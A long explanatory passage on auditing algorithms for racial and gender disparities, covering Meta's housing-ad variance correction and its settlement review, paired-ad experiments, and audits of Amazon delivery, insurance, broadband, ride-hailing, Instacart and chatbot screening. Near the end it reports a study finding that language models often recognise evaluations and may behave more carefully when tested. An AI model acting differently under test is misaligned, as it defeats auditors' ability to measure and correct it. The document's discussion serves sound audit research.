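VRS compares two figures for each group. The *eligible ratio* is the baseline, the group's weighted share of the eligible audience. Under the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), each user in that audience counts in proportion to how many ads of any kind Meta showed them in the past thirty days. If an eligible audience has equal numbers of men and women, but the women saw 60 ads each and the men 40, the eligible ratio for women is 60 percent. The *delivery ratio* is the group's share of the impressions of the ad itself.

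The gap between the two is what Meta and the Justice Department call *variance*, which is unrelated to the statistical variance used earlier to measure segregation:

**Variance = ½ × sum over all groups of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|**

For race there are four groups. An invented rental ad might look like this:

| | Black | Hispanic | White | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible ratio | 20% | 20% | 50% | 10% |
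| Delivery ratio | 30% | 22% | 40% | 8% |
| Difference, ignoring sign | 10 | 2 | 10 | 2 |

The differences add up to 24, and the variance is half of that, or 12 percent. This means 12 of every 100 impressions would have to go to someone in a different group for the ad to match its baseline.

VRS is meant to close the gap by changing bids. According to the evaluation by Imana and colleagues, a machine-learning module raises or lowers the ad's bid for a particular user by a multiplier before the auction. In the earlier warehouse example, the software bid $4, and the ad won the auction for Ann but lost the one for Beth to a rival ad with a total value of 0.10. Suppose the ad has reached too many people in Ann's group and too few in Beth's. A multiplier above 2 would raise the bid for Beth past $8 and win her auction, while a multiplier below two-thirds would lower the bid for Ann to less than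 $2.67 and lose hers. Either change reduces the variance, but only raising the bid for Beth shows the ad to anyone new. Meta doesn't tell advertisers what multipliers it used.

The module uses the latest measurement of the ad's variance and a string of numbers summarising the user to predict whether raising or lowering the bid will help. It never receives an individual user's race or gender, but the numbers summarising the user must carry some information related to both, or the module could not shift the audience.

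Meta takes gender from users' profiles. It estimates race with BISG at a probability threshold of 50 percent, so the labelling errors described earlier can hide part of a real skew. Meta also adds random noise to the counts, a technique called *differential privacy*, so that nobody can work out an individual's estimated race from them. It has not published how much noise it adds or how often it takes a new measurement.

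### The settlement's targets and the paid reviewer

The settlement didn't require every housing ad to match its baseline. It set targets for *coverage*, the percentage of ads whose variance stays within 10 percent or 5 percent. The targets rose in stages. For ads with more than 1,000 impressions, Guidehouse, the consulting firm that reviewed Meta's compliance, initially checked that at least 72.2 percent were within 10 percent for race. The final targets appear below, with the results for January to April 2024 from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024):

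| Variance limit | Target, ads with 300+ impressions | Achieved | Target, ads with over 1,000 | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, 10% | 90.2% | 94.2% | 91.7% | 95.5% |
| Gender, 5% | 78.3% | 84.2% | 84.5% | 87.5% |
| Race, 10% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 81.0% | 82.9% |
| Race, 5% | 56.8% | 59.5% | 61.0% | 64.3% |

Meta passed every test, but it met one of the targets for race by only 1.3 points. Nearly one in five housing ads could still have a racial variance above 10 percent.

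Meta proposed Guidehouse and paid its fees, with the Justice Department's consent. For each ad, Guidehouse received Meta's totals of impressions by group, recalculated the variance and coverage, and got exactly the figures Meta had reported. This confirms Meta's arithmetic but not the totals, because an error in them would affect both calculations.

Guidehouse had no data on individual users, so it tested Meta's process on an artificial dataset. Questions about the results led Meta to discover a fault that had made some of its samples of eligible users too small. Guidehouse also found that Meta had left out some ads that carried a second label, such as employment, alongside housing. It calculated that these and the other problems it found, even combined, were too small to have changed the verdict.

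However, Guidehouse ran no ads of its own and received no data on what advertisers paid. The settlement let it request any information it needed to verify the targets, and a court could resolve disputes over access. But the targets did not cover cost or the number of people reached, so this right gave Guidehouse little basis for investigating either.

### The same ad with and without VRS

To test what the reviewer had not, Imana and colleagues ran each ad twice, once declared as a housing ad, which turns VRS on, and once with no declaration. They couldn't use real housing ads, because Meta requires advertisers to declare those and may reject undeclared ones. Instead they used ads for golf, two universities, insurance, a financial product and a hair product associated with Black women. Meta does not appear to forbid labelling such ads as housing.

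Each audience came from 30,000 North Carolina voters, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. The tests of race used the voters' media markets to identify the race of the people reached. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20 and received about 1,500 impressions on average. Six ads, two traits and three audiences made 36 pairs, which cost no more than $1,440 in total.

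In all 18 pairs, the variance by race was above 10 percent without VRS and below 10 percent with it. With VRS, it was below 5 percent in 15 pairs. Because the test took race from voter records, it also showed that a correction based on BISG's uncertain labels could change the audience's make-up by recorded race. The gender tests were less informative because 15 of the 18 ads had a variance below 5 percent even without VRS.

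The correction also reduced the number of people who saw the ads. With VRS on, mean reach fell by 9.8 percent and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by an average of 12 percent. Both figures reflect the same drop in reach. If $20 reaches 902 people instead of 1,000, the cost per 1,000 rises by about 11 percent, to $22.17. The 12 percent figure, an average of 36 separate increases, is slightly higher.

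Imana and colleagues looked more closely at the six pairs of hair-product ads. In four of them, both groups being compared saw less of the ad when VRS was on. In a fifth, one group lost many viewers and the other did not make a matching gain. (They corrected an error in the figures for men after first publishing the paper, and say that it did not affect their conclusions.)

They then declared the same hair ad as an employment ad and as a credit ad, on three audiences each:

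| Declared as | Black share of impressions |
|---|---|
| Housing | 43–44% |
| Employment or credit | 55–60% |
| Nothing | 60–65% |

Against a baseline of 42 percent, the employment and credit versions had a variance of 13 to 18 percent, well above the limit for most housing ads. Meta extended VRS to these ads voluntarily and has published no targets for them, so it may apply a weaker correction. The test used only one ad, which had a strong skew to begin with, but it is still a good reason not to assume that a job ad on Meta gets the correction the settlement required for housing.

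### What could be wrong with the test

In earlier audits, both ads in a pair had the same target audience. Imana and colleagues gave the two versions separate audiences so that identical ads would not bid against each other for the same people. With separate audiences, one version could have faced tougher competition from other advertisers. The researchers drew the audiences at random from the same voter file and repeated every test three times, so uneven competition is unlikely to explain why racial variance fell in all 18 pairs. It could more easily have affected the smaller differences in cost.

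The baseline is a harder problem because only Meta knows an ad's eligible ratio. Imana and colleagues estimated it by averaging the delivery ratios of the ads that had VRS turned on. This is partly circular, because the ads' ratios will tend to be close to their own average even if VRS is steering all of the ads toward the wrong mix.

They had one independent check on the estimated ratios of 42 percent Black and 55 percent female, which were within about a point of the make-up of the accounts Meta had matched to their lists. That makes a large error unlikely. But the real baseline is weighted by how many ads each person sees, and the make-up of the matched accounts is not, so an error of a few points could remain. An error that size would matter for deciding whether an ad's variance was 4 or 6 percent, but much less for a hair ad whose audience went from over 60 percent Black to under 45.

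The 12 percent cost increase was measured on stand-in ads, so it is not an estimate of what landlords pay. A hair product probably attracts a more lopsided audience than a typical apartment does, and VRS may therefore have had to intervene more, and raise costs more, than it would for real housing ads.

Declaring an ad as housing could also change something besides VRS, such as how the software predicts clicks. Imana and colleagues inferred from public statements by Meta and the Justice Department that the declaration turns VRS on, and an outsider can't turn on VRS alone. Declaring an ad as employment or credit brings similar limits on targeting but produced far less correction, so those limits alone are unlikely to explain the larger correction in ads declared as housing.

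### Meeting the targets without wider access

Some of the system's weaknesses come from the settlement's metric, which counted impressions. If the baseline were half men and half women, an ad shown once each to 100 men and 100 times to a single woman would have no variance by gender. This extreme case shows why Imana and colleagues want targets for reach.

A second gap is that every ad above the minimum size counts equally toward coverage, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million. Meta could therefore meet its target without correcting the largest ads. To estimate the possible effect, Imana and colleagues sampled about 33,000 US political ads from 2024, for which Meta publishes spending and audience figures. The 81 percent target allows 19 percent of ads to miss the limit. If those were the largest ads in the sample, they would account for 79 percent of all impressions, compared with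 19 percent if they were chosen at random.

Housing ads may vary less in size than political ads, and nobody has shown that Meta favoured small ones. Guidehouse's figures are slight evidence against this, since coverage was higher among ads with more than 1,000 impressions than among all ads with at least 300. But 1,000 impressions is still a small campaign. Separate targets for small, medium and large ads would remove the doubt.

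The targets also permit *levelling down*, making groups equal by taking something away from the better-off one. If an ad with a baseline of half Black and half white users gets 600 impressions among Black users and 400 among white users, its variance is 10 percent. Cutting impressions among Black users to 400 brings the variance to zero without giving white users any more impressions. The hair-product results suggest this happens in practice, at least for some ads. Imana and colleagues suggest requiring that the total number of impressions not fall, or making Meta share the cost.

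Ebadolahi adds that VRS checks race and gender separately but not in combination. Suppose Black women, Black men, white women and white men should each receive a quarter of an ad's impressions. If Black men and white women get 40 percent each and the other two groups get 10 percent each, half the impressions still go to Black users and half to women. Both variances are zero, even though Black women receive 10 percent of the impressions instead of 25 percent.

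### Splitting the budget by group

A simpler repair is to divide the advertiser's money between groups before the auctions begin. Imana and colleagues compared one $20 ad run with VRS to four $5 ads aimed separately at Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In the vast majority of 36 comparisons, the split budget reached more people in every group, at a lower cost per person.

Equal budgets don't guarantee equal audiences, because some groups cost more to reach. But an advertiser can easily understand a split budget, while the multipliers in VRS are hidden. The result also undermines any claim that a fairer audience has to cost as much as it does under VRS.

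The comparison was with VRS and not with an ordinary ad, so it does not show that splitting a budget is free. Advertisers also can't split the budget themselves for housing, job and credit ads, where it would matter most, because Meta bars them from targeting those ads by gender and they seldom know the race of the people in their audience. Meta would have to divide the money for them, using the same estimates of race that VRS uses. That would make its use of race more explicit, and so more exposed to HUD's objection.

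### The trial on Google and the people without a label

Advertisers can split a budget by gender on Google when the ad isn't in a restricted category. Corpus and Koenecke tried this with the state agency that was advertising help for small businesses. But Google puts many users in an "unknown" gender group, often because they search without signing in, and an advertiser that runs one ad for men and another for women excludes all of them. A public agency has good reason to include these users. According to earlier research that Corpus and Koenecke cite, people who leave few traces online tend to be poorer, and non-binary people are also more likely to have no gender label.

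Missing labels also make skew harder to measure. Suppose Google labels 550 viewers male and 450 female, and gives no label to another 500. Men are 55 percent of the labelled viewers, but their share of the whole audience could be anywhere from 37 to 70 percent. Corpus and Koenecke ran simulations that assumed, for example, that half of the unlabelled users were men, or that 58 percent were, as one marketing firm estimates for Google's users overall. In the invented example, those assumptions make men 53 or 56 percent of the whole audience. VRS has a similar problem because it leaves users of unknown gender out of its gender calculation.

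Google doesn't let advertisers target users of unknown gender alone, but it does let them target those users together with men or with women. Corpus and Koenecke therefore alternated between two arrangements for six weeks in early 2025. In the first, one ad targeted women and another targeted men plus users of unknown gender. In the second, one ad targeted men and another targeted women plus users of unknown gender. They split the budget equally between the two ads. They ran two campaigns this way, one optimized for clicks on the ad and the other for further clicks on the agency's website.

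| Men's share of labelled impressions | Original ads | One gender plus unlabelled users | One gender only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking clicks on the ad | 55.0% | 54.7% | 52.2% |
| Seeking clicks on the website | 48.6% | 49.4% | 52.6% |

Corpus and Koenecke conclude that including unlabelled users reduced the skew at a lower cost than targeting by gender alone. The evidence on cost is fairly consistent, since in both campaigns impressions cost least in the original ads, more in the mixed ads, and most in the single-gender ads.

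The evidence on skew is weaker. In the campaign seeking clicks on the ad, the mixed ads changed men's share by only 0.3 points. The 99 percent confidence interval for that share, 53.3 to 56.1 percent, includes the original figure and excludes an even split. At the original campaign's size, the change would mean reaching about 400 more women. The single-gender ads would have reached over 4,000 more women, but nobody from the unlabelled group.

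Splitting the budget equally between single-gender ads did not equalize impressions. In the campaign seeking clicks on the ad, men accounted for 49.9 percent of spending but 52.2 percent of impressions, because women cost more to reach. If 1,000 impressions cost $50 for men and $55 for women, $100 spent on each buys 2,000 impressions for men and about 1,820 for women. To equalize impressions, the agency would have had to keep moving money toward women as prices became clear. In the other campaign, equal budgets turned a slight skew toward women into a larger one toward men.

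Timing also weakens the comparison with the original ads, which ran from April to November 2024. The split ads ran the following January and February, so a seasonal change in who was searching for business advice could explain some of the difference. Running both sets at the same time would have been more convincing, but the agency had a limited budget and an active campaign to run.

### VRS since the end of court oversight

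The settlement's orders bound Meta for four years, so court oversight was due to end on June 27, 2026. Neither Meta nor the Justice Department appears to have announced whether VRS has continued since then, or in what form.

Published reports had become scarce well before that. Guidehouse's fifth report, which verified compliance for May to August 2024, was still the latest on the Justice Department's case page in December 2025, although the settlement called for a new one every four months. Later reports may exist but not have been published. In December 2023 Meta promised to post the reports on a page of its own site "on an ongoing basis", but by July 2026 it had added nothing to that page.

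ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded in August that Meta's help page still had special categories for housing, employment and financial products, the last of which replaced credit. Meta's page explaining VRS was also still online that month. Neither fact shows that VRS is running, because the categories also trigger limits on targeting, and a company can leave an old page up.

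If VRS still runs on housing ads, Meta can now choose how strongly to correct their delivery, as it always could for job and credit ads. The 2025 evaluation found weak results for job and credit ads, which is a reason to check housing ads too.

An outsider could check the repair by repeating the hair-product test, after sorting the voters into Comscore's markets. If the version declared as housing again reached an audience about 43 percent Black, while the undeclared version's audience was more than 60 percent Black, the correction would still be working. By the sample-size formula used earlier, detecting a 17-point gap takes only about 110 viewers per ad, far fewer than $20 bought in the college audit. The auditor should still run several pairs of ads on fresh audiences.

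## Applying the method to other deployed AI systems

Outsiders can audit ad delivery because it meets four conditions, and the same conditions determine which other systems they can test:

1. An outsider can submit many real cases, as an advertiser does by buying ads, or can observe them in public records.
2. The outcomes are visible for each case, or at least for each place.
3. A comparison holds other causes fixed, as paired ads do.
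4. The outsider can link a place or a name to a racial group, and knows how often that link is wrong.

Services that vary by address come close to meeting all four. Journalists and researchers have tested several of them by joining offers or prices to census data. An outsider can measure these services in the same way whether an algorithm sets the prices, as in ride-hailing, or the offers depend mostly on ordinary business decisions, as may be true of broadband.

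### Amazon's delivery areas

In November 2015 two Bloomberg reporters, Spencer Soper and David Ingold, wanted to know how many people could get Amazon's new free same-day delivery. Amazon's website showed availability for one zip code at a time, but the page's source code contained the whole list. According to Knight Lab's *How a holiday shopping story led to an investigation of equal access* (2016), Bloomberg's team copied the list, combined it with census figures for small neighbourhoods, and calculated what share of each racial group lived in the areas served. The census figure for any one neighbourhood was rough (one part of Chicago had an estimated 687 Black residents, plus or minus 389), but such errors largely cancel out over a whole city.

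Census weighting is safer here than in an ad audit because Amazon offered service to either everyone in a zip code or no one.

According to GeekWire, Bloomberg found that Black residents of Atlanta, Chicago, Dallas and Washington were about half as likely as white residents to live in an area Amazon served. In Boston, Amazon left out three zip codes covering Roxbury, a mainly Black neighbourhood, but served all the areas around it.

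Amazon said it had not considered race and cited the number of Prime members in an area, local demand, the distance to a warehouse and whether its carriers could deliver until 9 p.m. Distance is a poor explanation for Roxbury, since vans were already reaching the neighbourhoods around it. Low Prime membership could explain the gap, but Amazon refused to give the reporters data on where its members lived. Even those data might not have revealed the cause, because slower delivery gives people less reason to join Prime.

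The audit therefore measured unequal access well but showed little about its cause. It still had an effect. By May 2016 Amazon had agreed to cover every zip code in the 27 cities where it offered the service, according to Fortune's *Amazon Bows To Pressure To Bring Same-Day Deliveries To Poor Areas* (2016). Bloomberg's team could check that promise with a script that compared Amazon's list with an earlier copy several times a day.

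A list of served zip codes can miss differences in the service people get. In December 2024 the attorney general of Washington, D.C., sued Amazon over slow deliveries in two zip codes. Hadero (2024), in *Lawsuit*, describes both as predominantly Black. According to the D.C. Office of the Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Sues Amazon*, more than 72 percent of Prime packages there arrived within two days in 2021. By 2023 the share had fallen to 25 percent in one zip code and 24 percent in the other. The citywide figure had risen above 74 percent, so a general slowdown can't explain the drop.

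The Washington, D.C., attorney general's office alleges that Amazon secretly decided in June 2022 to stop sending its own trucks to the two areas and to rely on slower carriers such as UPS. About 48,000 members there kept paying the full price. The office accuses Amazon of deceiving customers, not of racial discrimination. The attorney general accepts that a company may change its operations to protect its workers if it tells customers about the effects. Retail TouchPoints' *Washington, D.C. AG Sues Amazon for Secretly Excluding Prime Delivery* reports that Amazon denies the allegations.

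An outsider could have detected this slowdown by having volunteers across the city order the same item at the same time, but the delivery times would not have revealed the alleged decision behind it.

### Car insurance quotes

An insurance quote depends on the driver as well as the address, so an auditor has to hold the driver constant. ProPublica's *How We Examined Racial Discrimination in Auto Insurance Prices* did this with quotes from a commercial data provider. It used one invented customer, a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit, a clean record and a 2016 Toyota Camry, and changed only her zip code. Repeating the analysis with 43 other profiles gave similar results.

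A higher price in a minority neighbourhood could still reflect more accidents there. ProPublica asked every state for insurers' payouts by zip code, but only California, Illinois, Missouri and Texas supplied them. The reporters used these figures to measure risk:

**Average loss = dollars paid out for liability claims / number of cars insured**

For each insurer, the study fitted one curve relating price to average loss in minority zip codes and another for the remaining zip codes. Suppose that where the average loss is $220, the first curve gives a price of $360 and the second gives $300. The ratio is 1.2, so drivers in minority zip codes pay 20 percent more at the same measured risk.

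ProPublica reports that 33 of 34 Illinois companies charged over 10 percent more in minority zip codes, although its published table puts two of them, Garrison and USAA General Indemnity, at about 9 percent. The count was 9 of 18 in Texas and 8 of 21 in California, in both cases only among the riskier zip codes. In Missouri, ProPublica found that 21 of 25 companies had disparities that risk did not appear to justify. These counts overstate the number of independent results, because the 34 Illinois companies belonged to 15 groups, and companies in the same group often had nearly identical ratios.

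Everyone with the teacher's profile would get the same quote in a given zip code, so the finding doesn't require guessing any driver's race. But it relies on area averages for race and risk, and the risk figures are weaker because a few years of payouts are a noisy measure of how dangerous an area is. If minority zip codes really are riskier on average, a minority zip code and a white one with the same recorded payouts may still differ in risk, because the minority one is more likely to have had low payouts by chance.

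The payout data also combined all insurers, and one company's customers may differ from the rest. ProPublica could check this only for Nationwide, whose own loss figures appeared in a California filing. Those figures correlated only moderately with the state's (0.43), and using them raised the estimated disparity at a Nationwide subsidiary from 14 to 21 percent.

The results from Chicago are harder to interpret. Allstate Indemnity's ratio was 1.42 across Illinois but 1.015 within the city, so part of the statewide gap may reflect a difference between Chicago and the rest of the state. But Illinois law requires each insurer to charge a single price for bodily injury cover throughout Chicago, which would narrow any gap inside the city.

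Insurers had long said their prices were "color-blind and solely based on risk". Claims Journal's *Report Says Minorities Living in Urban Areas Pay More for Car Insurance* (2017) reports that an industry group called the new findings flawed.

Insurers must file their pricing rules with state regulators, so ProPublica could also look for how the disparities arose. In California, companies with too few claims in a zip code may pool it with others. The companies with the largest disparities had disclosed that they did this, some with clustering algorithms. ProPublica thinks pooling may have led insurers to rate some risky zip codes as less risky than the state estimated. Ad auditors have no comparable document for Meta's delivery system.

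### Broadband offers

For The Markup's *How We Uncovered Disparities in Internet Deals* (2022), reporters collected 1.1 million offers from the websites of AT&T, Verizon, CenturyLink and EarthLink. They automated the tools customers use to check what is available at an address, and sampled a tenth of the addresses they had for each small census area. The companies typically charged the same base price within a city regardless of speed. CenturyLink charged $50 a month for speeds from 0.5 to 200 megabits per second.

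The Markup classed offers slower than 25 megabits per second as the "worst deals". It then sorted each city's addresses into four groups by the white share of their census area and compared the least white group with the most white. In Oklahoma City, AT&T offered the worst deals to 51 percent of addresses in the least white group and 11 percent in the most white.

The Markup found a gap of at least five points in 66 percent of the 32 cities where it could compare areas by race, and in 92 percent of the 38 cities where it compared them by income. The offer is visible for each address, but race and income are area averages, so the study can't show whether Black and white households on the same street got different offers.

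Companies might build faster networks where more people live, where they face competitors or where more households buy broadband. When The Markup adjusted for these three factors, a racial gap of five points or more remained in 10 of the 32 cities. In Omaha, a gap of more than 31 points fell almost to zero, mainly because of the adjustment for competition. Income gaps remained in 26 of 38 cities, but The Markup's statement that disparities remained after adjustment in the vast majority of cities is too strong for race alone.

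Adjusting for the share of households that buy broadband may also have hidden part of the disparity. That share had the largest effect on the racial gaps in about 45 percent of the comparisons, but people are less likely to buy a connection if the only one on offer is slow, so low take-up may be partly a result of slow service rather than a reason for it.

The Markup published no significance tests in its main analysis, on a statistician's advice. A company that upgrades one neighbourhood changes thousands of offers at once, so a thousand addresses may reflect only a few decisions. The same concern applies to ad audits if the software's earlier outputs influence its later ones.

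None of the companies disputed charging the same price for different speeds. AT&T said the analysis ignored its cheaper plans and a federal subsidy for poorer households, and called any suggestion of discrimination "blatantly wrong". CenturyLink's parent company said it did not consider race when deciding where to offer service. An industry group argued that old networks can cost more to run than new ones. That might justify the equal prices, but it doesn't explain why the old networks are where they are.

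### Ride-hailing fares

Chicago requires ride-hailing companies to publish data on their trips, so researchers there don't have to order any rides. Pandey and Caliskan (2020), in *Disparate Impact of Artificial Intelligence Bias in Ridehailing Economy’s Price Discrimination Algorithms*, analysed about 68 million trips from 2018 and 2019. They calculated the average fare per mile for each census tract, an area of roughly 1,200 to 8,000 people, and compared tracts with different populations using a measure called Cohen's *d*:

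**d = (mean fare per mile in tracts below a threshold − mean in tracts above it) / standard deviation**

For example, suppose fares average $3.00 a mile in tracts that are less than half non-white and $3.20 in the others, with a standard deviation of $0.80. Then *d* is −0.25, and the minus sign means rides cost less in the whiter tracts. Pandey and Caliskan repeated the calculation at many thresholds and combined the results. For race, the combined figure was −0.32 by drop-off tract and −0.22 by pick-up tract. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The effect of age was larger, at almost 0.7, with higher fares in younger neighbourhoods.

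Taxis provide a partial comparison because their rates are fixed. Taxi fares per mile had no significant association with a tract's racial make-up, which suggests that something particular to ride-hailing services caused the pattern in their fares. But taxis and ride-hailing cars made different trips. Ride-hailing fares also depend on time, and trips ending in less white tracts took longer per mile, with a *d* of −0.31, so slow traffic might account for much of the difference in fares.

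Another possible cause is a shortage of drivers, which would raise prices in areas where demand is low. The published data list only completed rides, not unanswered requests or where drivers were waiting.

These results are also harder to connect to people than Amazon's delivery areas, because a passenger may not live where a ride begins or ends. Block Club Chicago (2020) interviewed a woman who lived in Lakeview East, on the North Side, and paid $20 to $30 for short work trips to schools on the South and West Sides. In the data, her high fares count toward those neighbourhoods. Pandey and Caliskan say that nobody can assume a rider's race from the tract, so their finding is about places.

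Uber replied that the study might not have accounted for land use, the purpose of trips and the time of day. Lyft called it "deeply flawed". Pandey and Caliskan told Block Club Chicago that their findings gave no direct insight into causes. That is more cautious than the paper, which calls any difference between neighbourhoods "AI bias".

One way to look for a cause is to rebuild the pricing algorithm. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Fairness in Black-box Algorithmic Markets*, trained a model on Chicago trips to predict fares from distance, duration, time and location, then used it to estimate what each of 5.8 million taxi trips would have cost by ride-hailing. This method compares prices for the same trip, but the model explained only 70 percent of the variation in fares, with a typical error of more than $5, so it could easily miss a racial difference of 50 cents. Liu and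 colleagues used it only to compare ride-hailing with taxis, and found no evidence that ride-hailing cost more.

The researchers had better data on drivers, who had reported their race and pay in a city survey, so they didn't need to infer race. Asian drivers had the lowest typical hourly earnings, at $12 to $13, but the researchers couldn't separate discrimination from other reasons for lower pay.

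### Grocery prices on Instacart

Area averages can't show whether a company charges customers of the same store different prices. A more recent audit, Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025), collected prices from individual customers instead. Researchers asked volunteers to put the same groceries from the same store into their Instacart carts at the same moment and send in screenshots. Of the 437 people who took part in September 2025, 193 supplied usable data.

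Instacart showed different people different prices for 74 percent of the items. One supermarket's eggs had five prices, from $3.99 to $4.79. For the whole basket, the gap between the lowest and highest totals averaged about 7 percent. Groundwork Collaborative converts this into $1,200 a year for a family of four, but a family would lose that much only if it always got the highest prices instead of the lowest. If Instacart assigned prices at random, most families' gains and losses would largely cancel out.

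The volunteers reported their own race, age, gender and income, and none of these explained the prices. This is better evidence about individuals than the address-based studies provide, because the store, time and basket were the same for everyone and nobody had to infer race from a map. But the sample was small. With, for example, 30 Black and 120 white shoppers and basket prices that typically varied by 3 percent around the average, the study would usually miss a racial gap smaller than about 1.2 percent.

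Some volunteers may also have opened their accounts just for the test. If Instacart's software set prices from people's past purchases, it would have had no purchase history to use for these shoppers. The result is therefore good evidence that Instacart ran price experiments, but weaker evidence that it never personalised prices in a way that correlates with race.

According to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*, Instacart ended its experiments with item prices on December 22, 2025, but said retailers and brands could still test promotions. In January 2026, New York's attorney general asked Instacart about its agreements with 14 retailers and brands. A state law in force since November 2025 requires companies to disclose when they use personal data to set prices. The attorney general's office can obtain documents that show what determined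 each price, which the screenshots could not show.

### Matched prompts for chatbots and screening tools

Auditors have no public data on where a chatbot's users live or which job applicants a ranking tool rejected, but they can send the system two requests that differ only in a name or a zip code. ProPublica's teacher example is an early version of this design. Researchers have also used it on ride-hailing. In an experiment that Pandey and Caliskan cite, Boston drivers cancelled on people with African-American-sounding names more than twice as often as on people with white-sounding names.

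Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 CVs to a screening tool twice, once with a name more common among white people and once with a name more common among Black people. The tool treats both copies alike in 935 cases. It accepts only the white-named copy in 40 cases and only the Black-named copy in 25. The acceptance rates differ by 1.5 points, and the test for chance uses just the 65 CVs on which the answers differed:

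**Z = (40 − 25) / √(40 + 25) = 1.86**

That falls just short of the usual two-sided threshold of 1.96. Chatbots can answer the same question differently each time, so the auditor should also send some identical pairs. If 60 in 1,000 identical pairs get different answers, most of the 65 disagreements are probably noise.

Wilson and Caliskan (2024) used this design with more than 500 real CVs and three language models that score how well a text matches a job description. White-associated names did significantly better in 85 percent of their tests, and women's names did significantly better than men's in only 11 percent. In *What's in a Name?*, Haim, Salinas and Nyarko (2024) asked chatbots for advice about named people, such as what to offer someone for a used bicycle. Names associated with Black women got the least favourable answers. Giving the model a relevant number, such as an estimate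 of the bicycle's value, largely removed the difference.

AI companies have since replaced the models in both studies, so the figures don't apply to current products. The studies also tested models directly, but an employer's tool adds its own instructions and cut-off scores.

Even a perfect test of this kind measures only the effect of the cue the auditor sent, not how the system treats the people who use it. If an employer removes names before the tool reads the applications, a bias against Black-sounding names harms nobody there. Another tool might ignore names but mark down graduates of certain colleges. It would pass the matched test, because both copies of the application list the same college, but it could still reject more Black applicants.

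The cue may also suggest something besides race, as when a first name hints at a person's age or social class. A chatbot can infer rents and school quality from a zip code, so different housing advice for two zip codes may be correct. ProPublica likewise needed data on insurers' payouts to check whether differences in premiums between zip codes reflected differences in risk.

Auditors could in principle audit ads inside chatbots as they have audited Meta's ads. When OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026, it said advertisers would receive overall figures such as views and clicks. An auditor could run paired ads but couldn't tell from these figures who saw them. The method would need a breakdown by region. To avoid relying on census averages, the auditor would also need a way to upload a list of people whose race is known.

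The table shows how far each system meets the four conditions:

| System | Real cases | Outcome visible for | Other causes held fixed | Link to race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's ads | Bought by the auditor | Each media market | Yes, by paired ads | Voter file, or BISG with measured error |
| Amazon's delivery areas | Observed | Each zip code | No | Area average only |
| Car insurance | Observed quotes | Each zip code | Driver yes, risk roughly | Area average only |
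| Broadband | Submitted by address | Each address | Partly, by statistics | Area average only |
| Ride-hailing fares | Observed | Each trip, by census tract | Partly, by comparison with taxis | Area average only, and riders may live elsewhere |
| Instacart's prices | Submitted by volunteers | Each shopper | Yes | Reported by the shopper |
| Chatbots and screening tools | Submitted, usually invented | Each answer | Yes | Only the cue in the prompt |
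| Ads in chatbots | Bought by the auditor | The whole ad, unless reports add regions | Yes, by paired ads | None without a regional report |

### How much access an auditor needs

Casper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that outside tests of this kind are not enough. Someone who can only send inputs and read outputs may never try the input that triggers a failure, and can't examine the parts of a system separately. They want auditors to be able to inspect and modify a model's internal workings (*white-box access*) and to see training data, documentation and the company's own test results.

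Their argument applies to the unanswered questions about ad delivery. With white-box access to Meta's models, an auditor could alter the data about a user and see whether the predicted chance of a click changed. The result would be direct evidence of what drives a skew in delivery. Discussing their college-ad audit, Imana and colleagues similarly complain that platforms give auditors no special access, which limits the alternative explanations auditors can rule out.

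Auditing from outside is useful because a company that grants access can also restrict it. Guidehouse, which reviewed Meta's fix for housing ads, had to work from totals that Meta supplied. Company data can also be less accurate than data an outsider collects. For years, US broadband companies reported their coverage to the federal regulator on a form that counted a whole census area as served if one address could get a connection. The Markup got better information from the companies' public websites.

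An outside auditor isn't fully independent, since Meta can withdraw a report or targeting option that an audit relies on. Outside tests are good at finding a disparity that a company has not disclosed, while internal records help explain why it exists. In the Washington delivery case, the figures show how much service worsened, but the claim that Amazon worsened it deliberately depends on evidence about an internal decision.

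In 2023, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann proposed *platform-supported auditing*. An auditor would submit an ad and an audience, and the platform would return the relevance scores its models gave to that audience, with random noise added to protect individuals. The auditor could then separate the models' predictions from the effects of price and competition, which isn't possible by buying ads alone. The auditor would have to trust that the scores were the ones used in real auctions, but could check them against the delivery of ordinary purchased ads.

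Users can also supply data themselves, as the Instacart volunteers did. This method, called *data donation*, gives an auditor results for individuals who can state their own race. But it takes effort, and fewer than half of the Instacart participants produced usable data. People who volunteer for a consumer group's experiment may also differ from other customers. According to Imana and colleagues, ad auditors have tried collecting data from volunteers, but voter files have proved cheaper and easier to obtain.

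Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives some researchers a right to apply for internal data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. A national regulator, not the company, decides whether they qualify, though the company can ask for changes to a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security. The detailed rules for these requests took effect on October 29, 2025.

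The right covers research into *systemic risks* in the EU, which include harm to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. A researcher could use it to study whether job ads reach fewer women. It would help less with race, because a platform can't provide data on users' race that it doesn't keep. The right doesn't cover studies concerned only with American users. It also excludes most employers' screening tools, because they are not large online platforms.

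Some AI models can recognise when they are being tested, and more access would not remove this problem. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, found that leading models could distinguish test conversations from real ones well above chance, though not as reliably as people could. A chatbot that receives the same CV 50 times under different names might therefore answer more carefully than it would for a recruiter.

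A purchased ad avoids most of this problem because Meta charges for it and shows it to real people. Meta could still learn to recognise an auditor's account, but the ad itself need not look like a test. The nearest equivalent for a screening tool is to send matched applications to real vacancies, as researchers have long done to study human recruiters. This tests the tool as the employer has set it up, but it takes up recruiters' time with fictitious applicants.
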